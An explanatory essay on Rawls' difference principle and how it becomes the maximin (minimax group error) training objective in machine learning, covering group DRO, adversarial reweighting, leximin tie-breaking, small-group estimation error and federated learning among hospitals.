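# Rawls' difference principle as a rule for machine learning

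## What the difference principle says and how it becomes a training objective

Under the American philosopher John Rawls' difference principle, inequalities of income, wealth and power are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the people who have least. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) defends the principle as part of a larger theory about liberty, opportunity and wealth.

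Machine-learning researchers adopted the principle because they face a similar problem. A model learns from examples about many people, and it usually serves some groups of them better than others. For example, a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents, and a diagnostic model misses more disease in some patients. Ordinary training does not correct this, because it lowers the average error over all examples, and a small group has little effect on that average. The Rawlsian alternative is to choose the model with the best result for its worst-served group. This rule is called the *maximin objective* because it maximises a minimum.

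Economists already used the term *maximin rule of choice* for a rule for deciding under uncertainty, which is to take the option whose worst outcome is best. To avoid confusion, Rawls asked them to keep the word "maximin" for that rule and not to use it for the difference principle, which is a principle of justice and, he thought, rests on much more than a dislike of risk. Whether the rule of choice can justify the principle is a separate dispute. Machine-learning papers mostly don't follow his usage, so it helps to distinguish the principle of justice, the rule of choice and the rule for training models.

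### Two principles in a fixed order

Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to what he called the basic structure of society: its constitution, its law of property and contract, its economy and the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these institutions come first because social cooperation requires them and because they deeply shape people's aims, characters and prospects.

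Rawls proposed two principles for the basic structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives their final wording, from 2001. The first guarantees every citizen the same full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, and the protection of the rule of law. The second sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. The first condition is that they must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their parents' class. The second condition, called the difference principle, is that the inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

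Liberty has strict priority over opportunity, and opportunity has strict priority over the difference principle. A government may not take away its poorest citizens' right to vote, even to raise their incomes. It also may not close a profession to a group, even if doing so would make everyone richer, including that group. The difference principle applies only to choices among arrangements that already meet the requirements of liberty and opportunity.

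The difference principle distributes what Rawls called primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. By the time the principle applies, liberties are equal and opportunity is fair, so the goods that still vary are income, wealth and the powers that go with positions of authority. Rawls compared people by how much of these goods they can expect over a lifetime, and deliberately did not consider how much satisfaction they get from them.

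Rawls was less sure how to pick out the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice* he offers two working definitions. The group is either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He admits that any such line is "somewhat ad hoc". In both cases he means people who take a full part in economic life and whose needs fall within the normal range. Critics objected that this leaves out people with serious disabilities, who may need far more than others to live equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls answered that other principles should govern their care.

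The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with four imaginary economies, each with a bottom, a middle and a top income group. In Economy A, every group gets 10,000. The three groups get 12,000, 30,000 and 80,000 in Economy B; 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000 in Economy C; and 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 in Economy D. The difference principle selects C because its bottom group gets more than the bottom group in any other economy, even though the gap between top and bottom is wider than in B and the three incomes add up to less than half of D's total.

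### Why inequality may grow, and where it must stop

Rawls' case for the principle rests largely on reciprocity, which he explained with a curve. The horizontal axis shows the prospects of a typical better-off person, and the vertical axis shows those of a typical worse-off person. The curve starts where the two are equal. As society lets the better-off earn more, the curve rises at first, because higher pay covers the cost of training and draws people into demanding work, so there is more to share and the worse-off gain too. After the curve peaks, every further gain for the better-off leaves the worse-off with less. Under the difference principle, society should go as far as the peak and no further.

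In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, nobody gains at anyone else's expense up to that point, and past it somebody does. This argument is appealing but not quite complete, because a point slightly past the top still leaves both people better off than equal shares would. Requiring only that everyone benefit relative to equality therefore permits that point too. Rawls recognized this gap, remarking that there are indefinitely many ways to make everyone better off than they would be under equality.

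Rawls closes the gap by claiming that nobody deserves their native talents or the family they grew up in. In his view, the better-off already profit from that luck, so giving their further gains any weight against the losses of the worse-off would favour them "twice over". Someone who thinks that talented people have a prior claim to whatever their talents can earn will reject this argument. Rawls replied that people are entitled to what the rules of a just system promise them, but that we cannot use an entitlement created by the rules to decide which rules to adopt. The whole argument depends on the claim about desert, which is relevant to machine learning when the "better-off" are a group of patients or speakers whose main advantage is that the training data include many of them.

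He also distinguished two ways a society can miss the top. Before the top, further gains for the better-off would also help the worse-off. Rawls called such a society "just throughout", though it is not yet the best it could be. Past the top, the better-off have so much that reducing it would help the worse-off, and the society is unjust. Other things equal, Rawls thought going past the top was the worse fault.

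### From citizens to groups, from institutions to models

Turning the difference principle into a training rule takes a few substitutions, one of which replaces citizens with groups. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because Rawls compared representative people, such as the typical unskilled worker, rather than named individuals. A researcher similarly compares the average member of one group with the average member of another. The groups may be demographic, or they may be the *clients* in federated learning, which are data holders, such as hospitals, that train a shared model together without handing over their records.

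In machine learning, accuracy, or some other measure of how well the model performs for a group, replaces primary goods. Candidate models replace institutions, and in practice these are all the parameter settings that training could reach. The least advantaged are the group with the lowest accuracy. The researcher draws the ad hoc line that bothered Rawls by choosing which groups to count. Philosophers dispute whether accuracy is the right good to use and whether a principle for whole societies applies to a single algorithm.

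The priority Rawls gives to liberty and fair opportunity has no counterpart after the substitutions, so a developer who wants either has to add it separately, as a constraint on which models are eligible. The reason for the curve's shape also changes. In Rawls' economy, high rewards make the better-off more productive, which benefits the others too. People don't work harder because a classifier predicts well for them. If accuracy for two groups rises together, the likely cause is that the groups share patterns, so what the model learns from plentiful data on one also applies to the other. If accuracy rises for one group but not the other, the model is probably using its limited capacity on patterns that hold for only one group.

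To write the rule down, number the groups from 1 to G. Let p_g be group g's share of the examples and let θ stand for the model's parameters. A *loss* is a penalty for a wrong or poor prediction, and R_g(θ), the *group error*, is the model's average loss on the members of group g. Average-loss training and the maximin objective then look like this:

```
Average-loss training:  choose θ to minimise  p_1·R_1(θ) + p_2·R_2(θ) + ... + p_G·R_G(θ)

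Maximin objective:      choose θ to minimise  max{ R_1(θ), R_2(θ), ..., R_G(θ) }
```

Average-loss training minimises the sum of the groups' errors, each weighted by the group's size. The maximin objective instead minimises the maximum group error, which is why many papers call it *minimax*. When error means the share of wrong answers, this is the same as maximising the minimum group accuracy.

Average-loss training weights each group's error by its share of the examples, p_g. If group A makes up 90% of the examples and group B 10%, any change that raises A's accuracy by one point and lowers B's by less than nine counts as an improvement. Under the maximin objective, the weights are not fixed. The largest group error equals the maximum of the weighted average λ_1·R_1(θ) + ... + λ_G·R_G(θ) over all non-negative weights λ that sum to one, because the average is largest when all the weight is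 on the worst group. Training under this objective therefore amounts to minimising a weighted average whose weights keep shifting towards whichever group is doing worst.

The worst-off group can differ from one model to another, whereas on Rawls' curve the same representative person is worst off at every point. Group B may have the lowest accuracy under one candidate model and group A under another. The objective then compares B's accuracy under the first model with A's accuracy under the second, without regard to which group each accuracy belongs to.

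One advantage Rawls claimed for his principle carries over to machine learning. To apply it, we need to know who is worst off and what would be better for them, but we don't need to add up one person's gains and another's losses on a common scale. Rawls contrasted this with utilitarianism, which needs such a scale because it judges arrangements by their total or average well-being. Likewise, if a researcher rescales every group's score by the same increasing function, the maximin choice stays the same, while the choice that maximises the average may change. Switching to a different measure can still change which group is worst off. Accuracy counts mistakes, whereas many losses also penalise a model for confidence in a wrong answer, so one group can do worse on accuracy and the other on average loss.

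### Three models

Suppose a developer has three candidate models. Group A makes up 90% of the people the models will serve and group B the other 10%. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 70 | 92.5 | 25 |
| Model 2 | 68 | 68 | 68.0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 88 | 75 | 86.7 | 13 |

Model 1 has the highest average accuracy, while strict equality favours Model 2. The difference principle, in its translated form, favours Model 3, because that model's lowest group accuracy is 75, compared with 70 for Model 1 and 68 for Model 2.

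The three models also lie on Rawls' curve. Model 2 is the starting point, where the two groups are equal. From Model 2 to Model 3, A gains 20 points and B gains 7. From Model 3 to Model 1, A gains 7 more and B loses 5. Model 1 still leaves both groups better off than Model 2 does, so it passes the weak test of mutual benefit, but it fails the stronger test because A's last 7 points come with a loss to B.

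Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people belong to A and 100 to B. Choosing Model 3 over Model 1 means that five fewer members of B get a wrong prediction, but 63 more members of A do. A utilitarian will find that hard to accept, particularly if a mistake does as much harm to a member of A as to a member of B. A Rawlsian has to reply with the argument about luck, that A's members did nothing to deserve a model that fits them better, so their extra accuracy can't justify leaving B worse off. Whether that is convincing probably depends on how much harm a mistake does, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

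The maximin objective departs slightly from Rawls further down the ranking. It places Model 1, with a minimum of 70, above Model 2, with a minimum of 68. But Model 1 lies past the top of the curve and Model 2 before it, and Rawls considered overshooting the greater fault, other things equal. The objective misses this difference because it scores each model by a single number, which doesn't show which side of the top the model is on.

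The *average with a floor* is a compromise between the average and the minimum. It maximises the average once everyone is above a set minimum. Rawls called the economic version restricted utility and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conceded that views of this kind are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. He objected that people will keep disagreeing about where to set the minimum. The same objection applies to models. In this example, the rule selects Model 1 with a floor of 70 but Model 3 if the floor is raised by two points of accuracy to 72.

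### Position, gap, gain and share

Researchers who try to help the worst-served group measure at least four different quantities among them, and these are easy to confuse.

*Absolute position* is how well the model serves a group, regardless of how it serves other groups. The *gap*, or relative position, is the difference in performance between groups. The other two compare the new model with a stated baseline model. *Absolute gain* is a group's improvement over the baseline in points of accuracy or loss, and *relative improvement* is the share of the group's possible improvement that the new model achieves.

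Calculating that share requires knowing how much improvement was possible. Some of a model's error is *irreducible error*, which no model can remove because the data do not determine the answer. For example, two patients may have identical records, but only one falls ill. The source of such error is usually called aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the developer's old model scores 80 for A and 60 for B, and the best scores any model could reach are 96 for A and 85 for B. The three candidates then compare as follows, with A's figure first.

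| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 95 and 70 | 68 and 68 | 88 and 75 |
| Gap | 25 | 0 | 13 |
| Absolute gain | +15 and +10 | −12 and +8 | +8 and +15 |
| Relative improvement | 94% and 40% | −75% and 32% | 50% and 60% |

Maximising the lowest absolute position selects Model 3, as before, while minimising the gap selects Model 2. Maximising the smallest absolute gain selects Model 1, where every group gains at least 10 points, whereas A gains only 8 under Model 3. Maximising the smallest relative improvement selects Model 3 again (50%, against 40% for Model 1), but by this measure A is the worst-off group under Model 3, even though predictions are 88% accurate for A and only 75% for B.

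The last result is also sensitive to the estimate of B's best attainable score. If that score were 78 instead of 85, Model 1 would give B 56% of its possible improvement and would win, even though no predictions had changed. In real data, nobody can observe the best attainable score directly.

Irreducible error also causes a problem for absolute position. If B's data are so noisy that no model could score above 75 for B, then Model 3 is already as good for B as possible, and under the maximin objective it would tie with a fourth model that scores 91 for A and 75 for B. *Leximin* breaks such ties. Among models that are equally good for the worst-off group, it picks the one that is best for the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Rawls stated this version himself but doubted that it would ever matter, since in a real economy some of a large gain to the rich could surely be used to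 help the poor. A developer can't count on this, because accuracy can't be transferred from A to B.

*Levelling down* means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping the worst-off. Replacing Model 1 with Model 2 is levelling down, since it closes the 25-point gap by lowering A by 27 points and B by 2. Replacing Model 1 with Model 3 also lowers A, but it is not levelling down because B gains. A rule based only on the gap does not distinguish between a gap that closed because B rose and one that closed because A fell.

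Rawls' principle concerns, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, "the absolute position of the least advantaged group rather than their relative position". Rawls writes that once we have found the worst-off, "it does not matter how much worse off" they are than the others. Much of the research on fair algorithms is instead mostly about whether some rate is equal across groups. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) objects that even a definition of minimax fairness presented as Rawlsian is comparative, because it requires that no subgroup suffer more systematic errors than the others. That definition counts Model 2 as fair but not Model 3.

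Some egalitarians still care about the size of the gap because they see a small one as a mark of solidarity. Others point out that people who have far more than their neighbours can gain power over them. Rawls addressed the worry about power with his principle of equal liberties, which forbids inequalities large enough to undermine fair political rights. The maximin objective, used alone, has no such principle taking priority over it.

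Rawls uses gains over a baseline to justify the difference principle, but not to apply it. In his reciprocity argument, he starts from equal shares and considers who benefits from departing from them. When applying the principle, though, he held that people's gains since that imaginary starting point are "irrelevant" and largely impossible to work out anyway; the rule is to make the lowest position as high as possible. A researcher who maximises the smallest gain over an earlier model may therefore have good reasons, but they don't come from the text of the difference principle.

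## A classifier trained to minimise its largest group error

Training a model on the maximin objective is difficult because the group with the largest error can change whenever the model changes. Researchers handle this by treating training as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses a model, and the adversary tries to maximise the learner's weighted error by choosing how much each group's errors count. In the simplest case, there is one classifier and the developer knows which group every training example belongs to.

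### The learner and the adversary

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, describe a version of the game in which the adversary is a "regulator". The weights start at the groups' shares of the data, so the first round is ordinary average-loss training. In each round t, the learner finds the model θ_t with the lowest weighted error. The adversary then updates the weights:

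```
λ_g  ←  λ_g · exp( η · R_g(θ_t) )      for every group g
```

Here λ_g is group g's weight, R_g(θ_t) is its error under the model the learner has just chosen, and η is a step size that controls how fast the weights change. A group with a higher error gains weight relative to groups with lower error.

Take the developer's three candidate models again. Model 1 has an error of 5% for group A and 30% for group B, Model 2 has 32% for both, and Model 3 has 12% for A and 25% for B. With a step size of 6, and weights rescaled to add up to one, the first three rounds look like this (Model 2 never comes close to winning):

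| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weighted error, Model 1 | Weighted error, Model 3 | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7.5% | 13.3% | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13.3% | 16.3% | Model 1 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 22.3% | 21.0% | Model 3 |

After the first round, the adversary multiplies A's weight by exp(6 × 0.05), or about 1.35, and B's by exp(6 × 0.30), or about 6.05. The learner switches to Model 3 once B's weight passes 0.58. It then keeps Model 3, because B is still the worse-off group under that model and B's weight keeps growing.

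The game doesn't always settle on one model. Suppose the developer adds a Model 4, with an error of 28% for A and 20% for B. A's weight rises whenever the learner picks Model 4, and B's rises whenever it picks Model 3, so the learner keeps switching between them. The algorithm therefore returns the models from all the rounds, not just the last, and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture approaches 38% Model 3 and 62% Model 4, which gives both groups an error of about 21.9%. That is lower than the largest group error of any single model, though some people may object to a prediction that depends partly on chance.

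Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026) note in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* that the simplest gradient methods for such games can cycle or spiral away from the solution, and that most guarantees therefore cover only the average over rounds. The guarantee for their own solvers covers the last round, and they tested the solvers on minimax group fairness and other problems.

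Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups, ln K / (2ε²) rounds bring the largest group error within ε of the lowest possible. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds, each of them a full training run. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. This is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers, for which they call their algorithm "a principled heuristic".

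The game resembles one of Rawls' own arguments. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, imagines a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then chooses whose place in it the designer must take. The designer's best strategy is to make the worst place as good as possible, which is the maximin rule. Cousins then restricts the opponent and obtains rules that lie between maximin and the average. In the original three-model game, for instance, the learner would stay with Model 1 if the adversary could never give B more than half the weight.

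### From bird photographs to intensive care

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made the game practical for large neural networks a year before Diana and colleagues' work. Its method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), is named for its goal of doing well on any mixture of the groups that might appear later, which amounts to the maximin objective. Group DRO takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, and then adjusts the model slightly, in proportion to that weight. Because it doesn't retrain the model in every round, training takes about as long as usual.

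The classifier was tested on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a few. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model predicts hair colour, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" can wrongly suggest a contradiction.

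At first the method mostly failed. A large network can memorise its training data, so its training error is close to zero for every group, and the adversary has no group with a much larger error to give more weight. On CelebA, group DRO got 41.1% of the worst group right on new images, exactly the same as ordinary training, while both were right about 95% of the time on average. Either a strong penalty on large parameters or ending training early stopped the network from memorising. The model then makes some errors in training, and the adversary's weights influence which groups those errors affect. The results after tuning are below. "Equal sampling" means that the model sees every group equally often.

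| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Equal sampling achieves most of the improvement on the two image tasks, so the adversary isn't always essential. But on MultiNLI, equal sampling leaves the worst group slightly worse off than ordinary training does, apparently because it gives too much weight to a rare group that isn't the hardest one. Minimising the largest group error lowers average accuracy only slightly in all three tasks, partly because they contain a shortcut that the model can stop using without losing much accuracy elsewhere, which isn't true of every dataset.

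*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) applied the objective to people, and average accuracy fell further. In one test, a model had to predict from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die. The researchers divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died, because ordinary training produced poor predictions for those who died. The ordinarily trained model was right for 89.5% of all patients but only 19.0% of the worst-served group. The maximin model raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.6% and lowered the average to 76.2%. Since most patients survived, much of that 13-point fall probably comes from false alarms about survivors. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what doctors do when the model predicts that a patient will die.

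Later tests have mostly confirmed that the method helps the worst group. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.5% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 78.9%. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that some ways of dividing the data into groups improved the worst group's accuracy, while others pushed it below the baseline. The dividing line between groups, which Rawls called somewhat ad hoc, can therefore determine whether the rule helps the people it is meant for.

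Some alternatives to group DRO need less computation. One is to train a network in the ordinary way and then retrain only its last layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that this keeps average accuracy close to that of ordinary training, but that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the developer balances the classes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO with several newer methods when minority examples were very scarce. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions to correct it generally did better. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

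### Why equal error rates can hurt the worst-off

Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, named the maximin model the Rawls classifier. They also split each demographic group by the true answer. In lending, this separates the applicants in group A who would repay from those who would default, and does the same for group B. The Rawls classifier minimises the largest of the four error rates. They split the groups this way because a model can be accurate for a group overall but wrong about most of its members who would repay, if there are few of them.

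At least two of these groups therefore always share the largest error, one whose true answer is yes and one whose true answer is no, unless the classifier gives everybody the same answer. For example, a lender who is too strict with good borrowers can relax the threshold, which lowers the error for good borrowers and raises it for bad borrowers until the two errors are equal.

Shah and colleagues use the Rawls classifier to argue against the more common approach of maximising accuracy while requiring equal or nearly equal error rates across groups. Only some of the available models meet that requirement, so imposing it can't reduce the lowest error achievable for the worst-off group and may well increase it. In the three-model example, requiring equal error rates leaves only Model 2, so B's error is 32% instead of the 25% it would be under Model 3.

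Diana and colleagues found this when they used COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by race and sex. The largest group error under the maximin model was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. The equal-error model gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the worst-served group had a higher error than under the maximin model. These are errors on the training data, which are useful for comparing what two algorithms can achieve but not for predicting how they would do on new defendants.

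Not all of that loss is due to equality itself. A developer who is allowed to use group membership could start from the maximin model and add random mistakes for the better-served groups until every group's error was 0.325. Martinez and colleagues prove that this method is never worse for any group than training an equal-error model directly. It leaves the worst-off group's error unchanged and raises everyone else's, which is pure levelling down. Shah and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where the law or a lack of data prevents a model from treating groups differently, since equality may then be possible only by making the model worse for everyone.

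### When maximin and equality agree

The rule that equalises group errors and the rule that minimises the largest one sometimes select the same model. Suppose a model has the same error for every group and is efficient, meaning that no other model has a lower error for every group. Any model with a smaller largest error would have a lower error for every group, so no such model exists and the equal model is also the maximin model. Martinez and colleagues prove a version of this, and *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses the same fact to search for the maximin solution among models that are both equal and efficient.

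Irreducible error is the usual obstacle to making the groups' errors equal. Martinez and colleagues show that, for two common losses and with unlimited data, a group's error is the sum of a part that no model can remove and a part that measures how far the shared model is from the best one for that group. If the first part is much larger for group A than for group B, their errors can be made equal only by predicting B's outcomes worse than necessary.

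The two rules are more likely to agree when a model distributes something scarce that it can move from one group to another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study decisions such as which patients should get a limited number of specialist appointments. They measure a group's benefit as the share of its members who both need an appointment and get one. If the clinic uses all its appointments, every group could still benefit from more, and the clinic may treat groups differently, then maximin leads to equal benefits, because the clinic can keep moving appointments from a group that is ahead to one that is behind. If the groups also have the same rate of disease, this is also the best allocation under *equal opportunity*, a standard fairness rule that requires people who need the resource to have the same chance of getting it in every group.

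Maximin can reduce the total number of people a model helps when the data are better for one group than another. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments and serves two equally large groups with the same rate of disease. Group A has detailed medical records, so 80% of the patients the model selects from it are ill. Group B's records are poor, and only 20% of those selected from it are ill. Assume that these rates hold however the clinic splits the appointments. The clinic would find the most patients, 80, by giving every appointment to A. Maximin, which maximises the number found in the group with fewer found, requires it to give 20 appointments to A and 80 to B. It then finds 16 patients in each group, or 32 in total. If only 2% of those selected from B were ill, nearly all the appointments would go to B and the clinic would find about four patients in total.

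Bachmat and Livni Navon show that there is no general limit to this loss. Maximin gives most of the appointments to the group the model knows least about, because each appointment does less good there. Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest alternatives, including *proportional fairness*, which for two groups of equal size maximises the product of the groups' benefits instead of the smaller benefit. In the example, it gives each group 50 appointments and finds 50 patients. With an accurate model, it always finds at least half as many patients as the clinic could find without a fairness rule. An egalitarian might answer that the clinic should improve B's records, but that takes time, and the clinic has to allocate this week's appointments with the records it has.

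### Ties and how to break them

When one group's error can't be reduced below a certain level, very different models can tie under the maximin objective. If no model can get group A's error below 30%, a model with 30% error for A and 5% for B scores the same as one with 30% for both. Poor data for one group can therefore leave the objective with no reward for reducing other groups' errors below that group's.

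Shah and colleagues present the Rawls classifier as efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. They prove the slightly weaker result that it minimises a weighted sum of the groups' errors, in which some weights may be zero. So no other classifier is better for every group, but one may still be better for a group with zero weight and no worse for the rest. In the game, B's weight never reaches zero, so a learner that solved every round perfectly would still give B a 5% error rather than 30%. But the weight soon becomes so small that it may have no effect on ordinary, approximate training.

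Leximin fixes this by breaking ties in favour of the next-worst-off group. A developer can apply it in stages, first finding the lowest possible value for the largest error, then holding that group at this level while minimising the next-largest error. In the example, leximin selects the model with 5% for B.

Diana and colleagues break ties differently. Among the models with the smallest possible largest error, they take the one with the lowest overall error. With two groups this gives the same answer as leximin, but with three it may not. Suppose that A, B and C make up 10%, 80% and 10% of the population and that A's error can't fall below 30%:

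| | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 10% | 28% | 13.8% |
| Model Y | 30% | 15% | 20% | 17.0% |

Breaking the tie by overall error selects Model X, which favours the large group B. Leximin selects Model Y, because its second-largest error is 20%, compared with 28% for Model X. Leximin therefore stays closer to Rawls' concern for people with less. Diana and colleagues also let the developer raise the limit on group error above its lowest possible value to reduce the overall error further, which turns their method into an average with a floor.

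Ties can be very common. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, scored each search engine entered in a 2021 passage-ranking competition by its result on its worst query. 83% of the entries were tied, mainly because almost every system fails completely on some query. Leximin separated them, and its order was quite different from the order by average score, with one system falling from 6th to 36th place and another rising from 25th to 11th. However, Diaz compared single queries, whereas the average error of a large group rarely reaches its worst possible value, so a developer comparing a few groups should expect fewer exact ties.

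Leximin doesn't solve the problem of near-ties. If one model has an error of 29.9% for both groups, and another has 30% for group A and 5% for group B, leximin selects the first. B's error is then 24.9 points higher than under the second model, while A's is only a tenth of a point lower, a difference that is usually just noise in measured errors.

### What small groups do to the estimate

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows each group's true error, but in practice they estimate it from examples, and the worst-served group is often the smallest. If a model gets 75% right on a group with only 56 test examples, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. With 5,600 examples, it is about one point. Diana and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a group's measured and true error. The bound is roughly proportional to one over the square root of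 the group's size. For the maximin objective, the smallest group determines the bound, however much data there is on the others.

The largest of several noisy error estimates tends to overstate the largest true error. Suppose ten groups each have a true error of 25% and 56 examples. The highest measured error among them will typically be around 34%. The adversary will then raise the weight of a group that only looks worse than the others because of chance in its sample.

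Small groups are also easier to overfit, meaning that the model learns the peculiarities of the training examples and does much worse on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on Waterbirds even with a strong penalty against memorising. Accuracy on new images was 15.4 points lower than in training for the smallest group, but only one point lower for the largest. The adversary sees only the training error, so it underestimates how badly the model serves the small group. They corrected for this by adding a term to each group's training loss before looking for the largest:

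```
choose θ to minimise  max over g of  { R_g(θ) + C/√n_g }
```

Here R_g(θ) is the group's training loss, n_g is its number of examples, and C is a constant the developer must choose. A group a hundred times smaller than another has ten times as much added to its loss. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high improved results for small groups at the expense of large ones.

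A developer chooses C, or the strength of the penalty, by comparing models on validation data, a separate set of examples kept for this purpose. Delzer and Bender criticise earlier studies, including that of Sagawa and colleagues, for using validation sets with plenty of minority examples. When they made those examples as scarce in validation as in training, the choice of settings became unreliable. A hospital with 56 patients from some group can't set most of them aside for tuning, so it should probably expect smaller gains than the published ones.

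The natural remedy is to collect more data, but how much data to collect on a group is a separate question from how much its errors should matter. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) considers a planner who must use one linear model for two groups. The planner first decides on moral grounds how much a given error matters in each group. The amount of data on a group then determines only how accurately the planner can find the best model under those weights. In the paper's words, a group can "be oversampled without receiving greater normative weight".

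They also work out how to divide a fixed number of examples between the groups. If the planner already knows how each group's characteristics are distributed, the best division is approximately

```
n_A / n_B  =  (w_A · σ_A) / (w_B · σ_B)  ×  √(T_A / T_B)
```

where w is a group's moral weight, σ is the amount of noise in its outcomes, and T measures how widely its characteristics vary, adjusted for their relevance to the planner's objective. If the groups matter equally and differ only in that B's outcomes are twice as noisy, the planner should collect twice as many examples from B. If the planner doesn't know the distributions, and the same characteristics predict quite different outcomes in the two groups, it is better to collect similar numbers from both, even if one has a greater moral weight.

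Too little data can also change who benefits. Fallah and colleagues show that a small mistake in estimating the model has a very small effect on the planner's weighted total, because the two groups' gains and losses nearly cancel out. The effect on each group can be much larger, with one group's error rising and the other's falling. A planner who gave B extra weight may end up with a model that serves B less well than intended, with little change in the total.

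Their results apply to fixed moral weights, but under the maximin objective the adversary sets the weights from the measured errors alone. A group with high error because the developer has few examples of it receives the same extra weight as a group whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict, although more examples would help only the first group.

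## Hospitals training one model on data of unequal quality

The reason a group has poor data may also matter morally. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, imagine three hospitals in one network that train a shared model to classify brain tumours in MRI scans. They consider several ways in which the hospitals' data might differ and match each with a principle of justice:

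| How the hospitals differ | Principle | What the shared model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A is rural and sees few patients | Difference principle | Raise A's performance, although B and C could manage alone |
| A can't afford a good scanner | Equality | Perform similarly at all three hospitals |
| A has the money but put less effort into its scans | Desert | Perform better at B and C |
| Each region has different types of tumour | Utilitarianism | Be as accurate as possible overall |

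The example extends one by Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, about a hospital with less data than its partner. They suggest aiming for similar error rates if the hospital lacks resources, but rewarding the partner if the hospital made less effort.

Hospital A may control neither its rural location nor the quality of its scanner, so it is hard to see why the first should call for the difference principle and the second for equality. If A's scans are too blurred to classify well, the model can be equally accurate for A, B and C only if it gets worse for B and C, which the difference principle would not require. Low effort is a harder case for a Rawlsian because A's managers chose it. But the model's mistakes would harm A's patients, who didn't decide how much the hospital spent on imaging.

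### Averaging models instead of pooling records

The standard way to train a shared model without pooling data is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed for mobile phones. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the new parameters, which the server averages:

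```
new θ  =  (n_A/n)·θ_A  +  (n_B/n)·θ_B  +  (n_C/n)·θ_C
```

Here θ_A is hospital A's version of the model, n_A is A's number of scans, and n is the total across the hospitals. The server sends the average back to the hospitals, and the next round begins. The scans never leave the hospitals, although the parameters can still reveal something about the scans.

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two models can produce a better model than either one if both started from the same random parameters, but that it fails if they started from different ones. In federated averaging, all the clients start each round from the same model.

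Suppose A has 200 scans and B and C have 900 each. A's version of the model then counts for 10% of the average. A also takes fewer training steps per round, because each step uses a fixed number of scans. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) point out in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that large clients therefore influence the model through both their weight and their extra steps.

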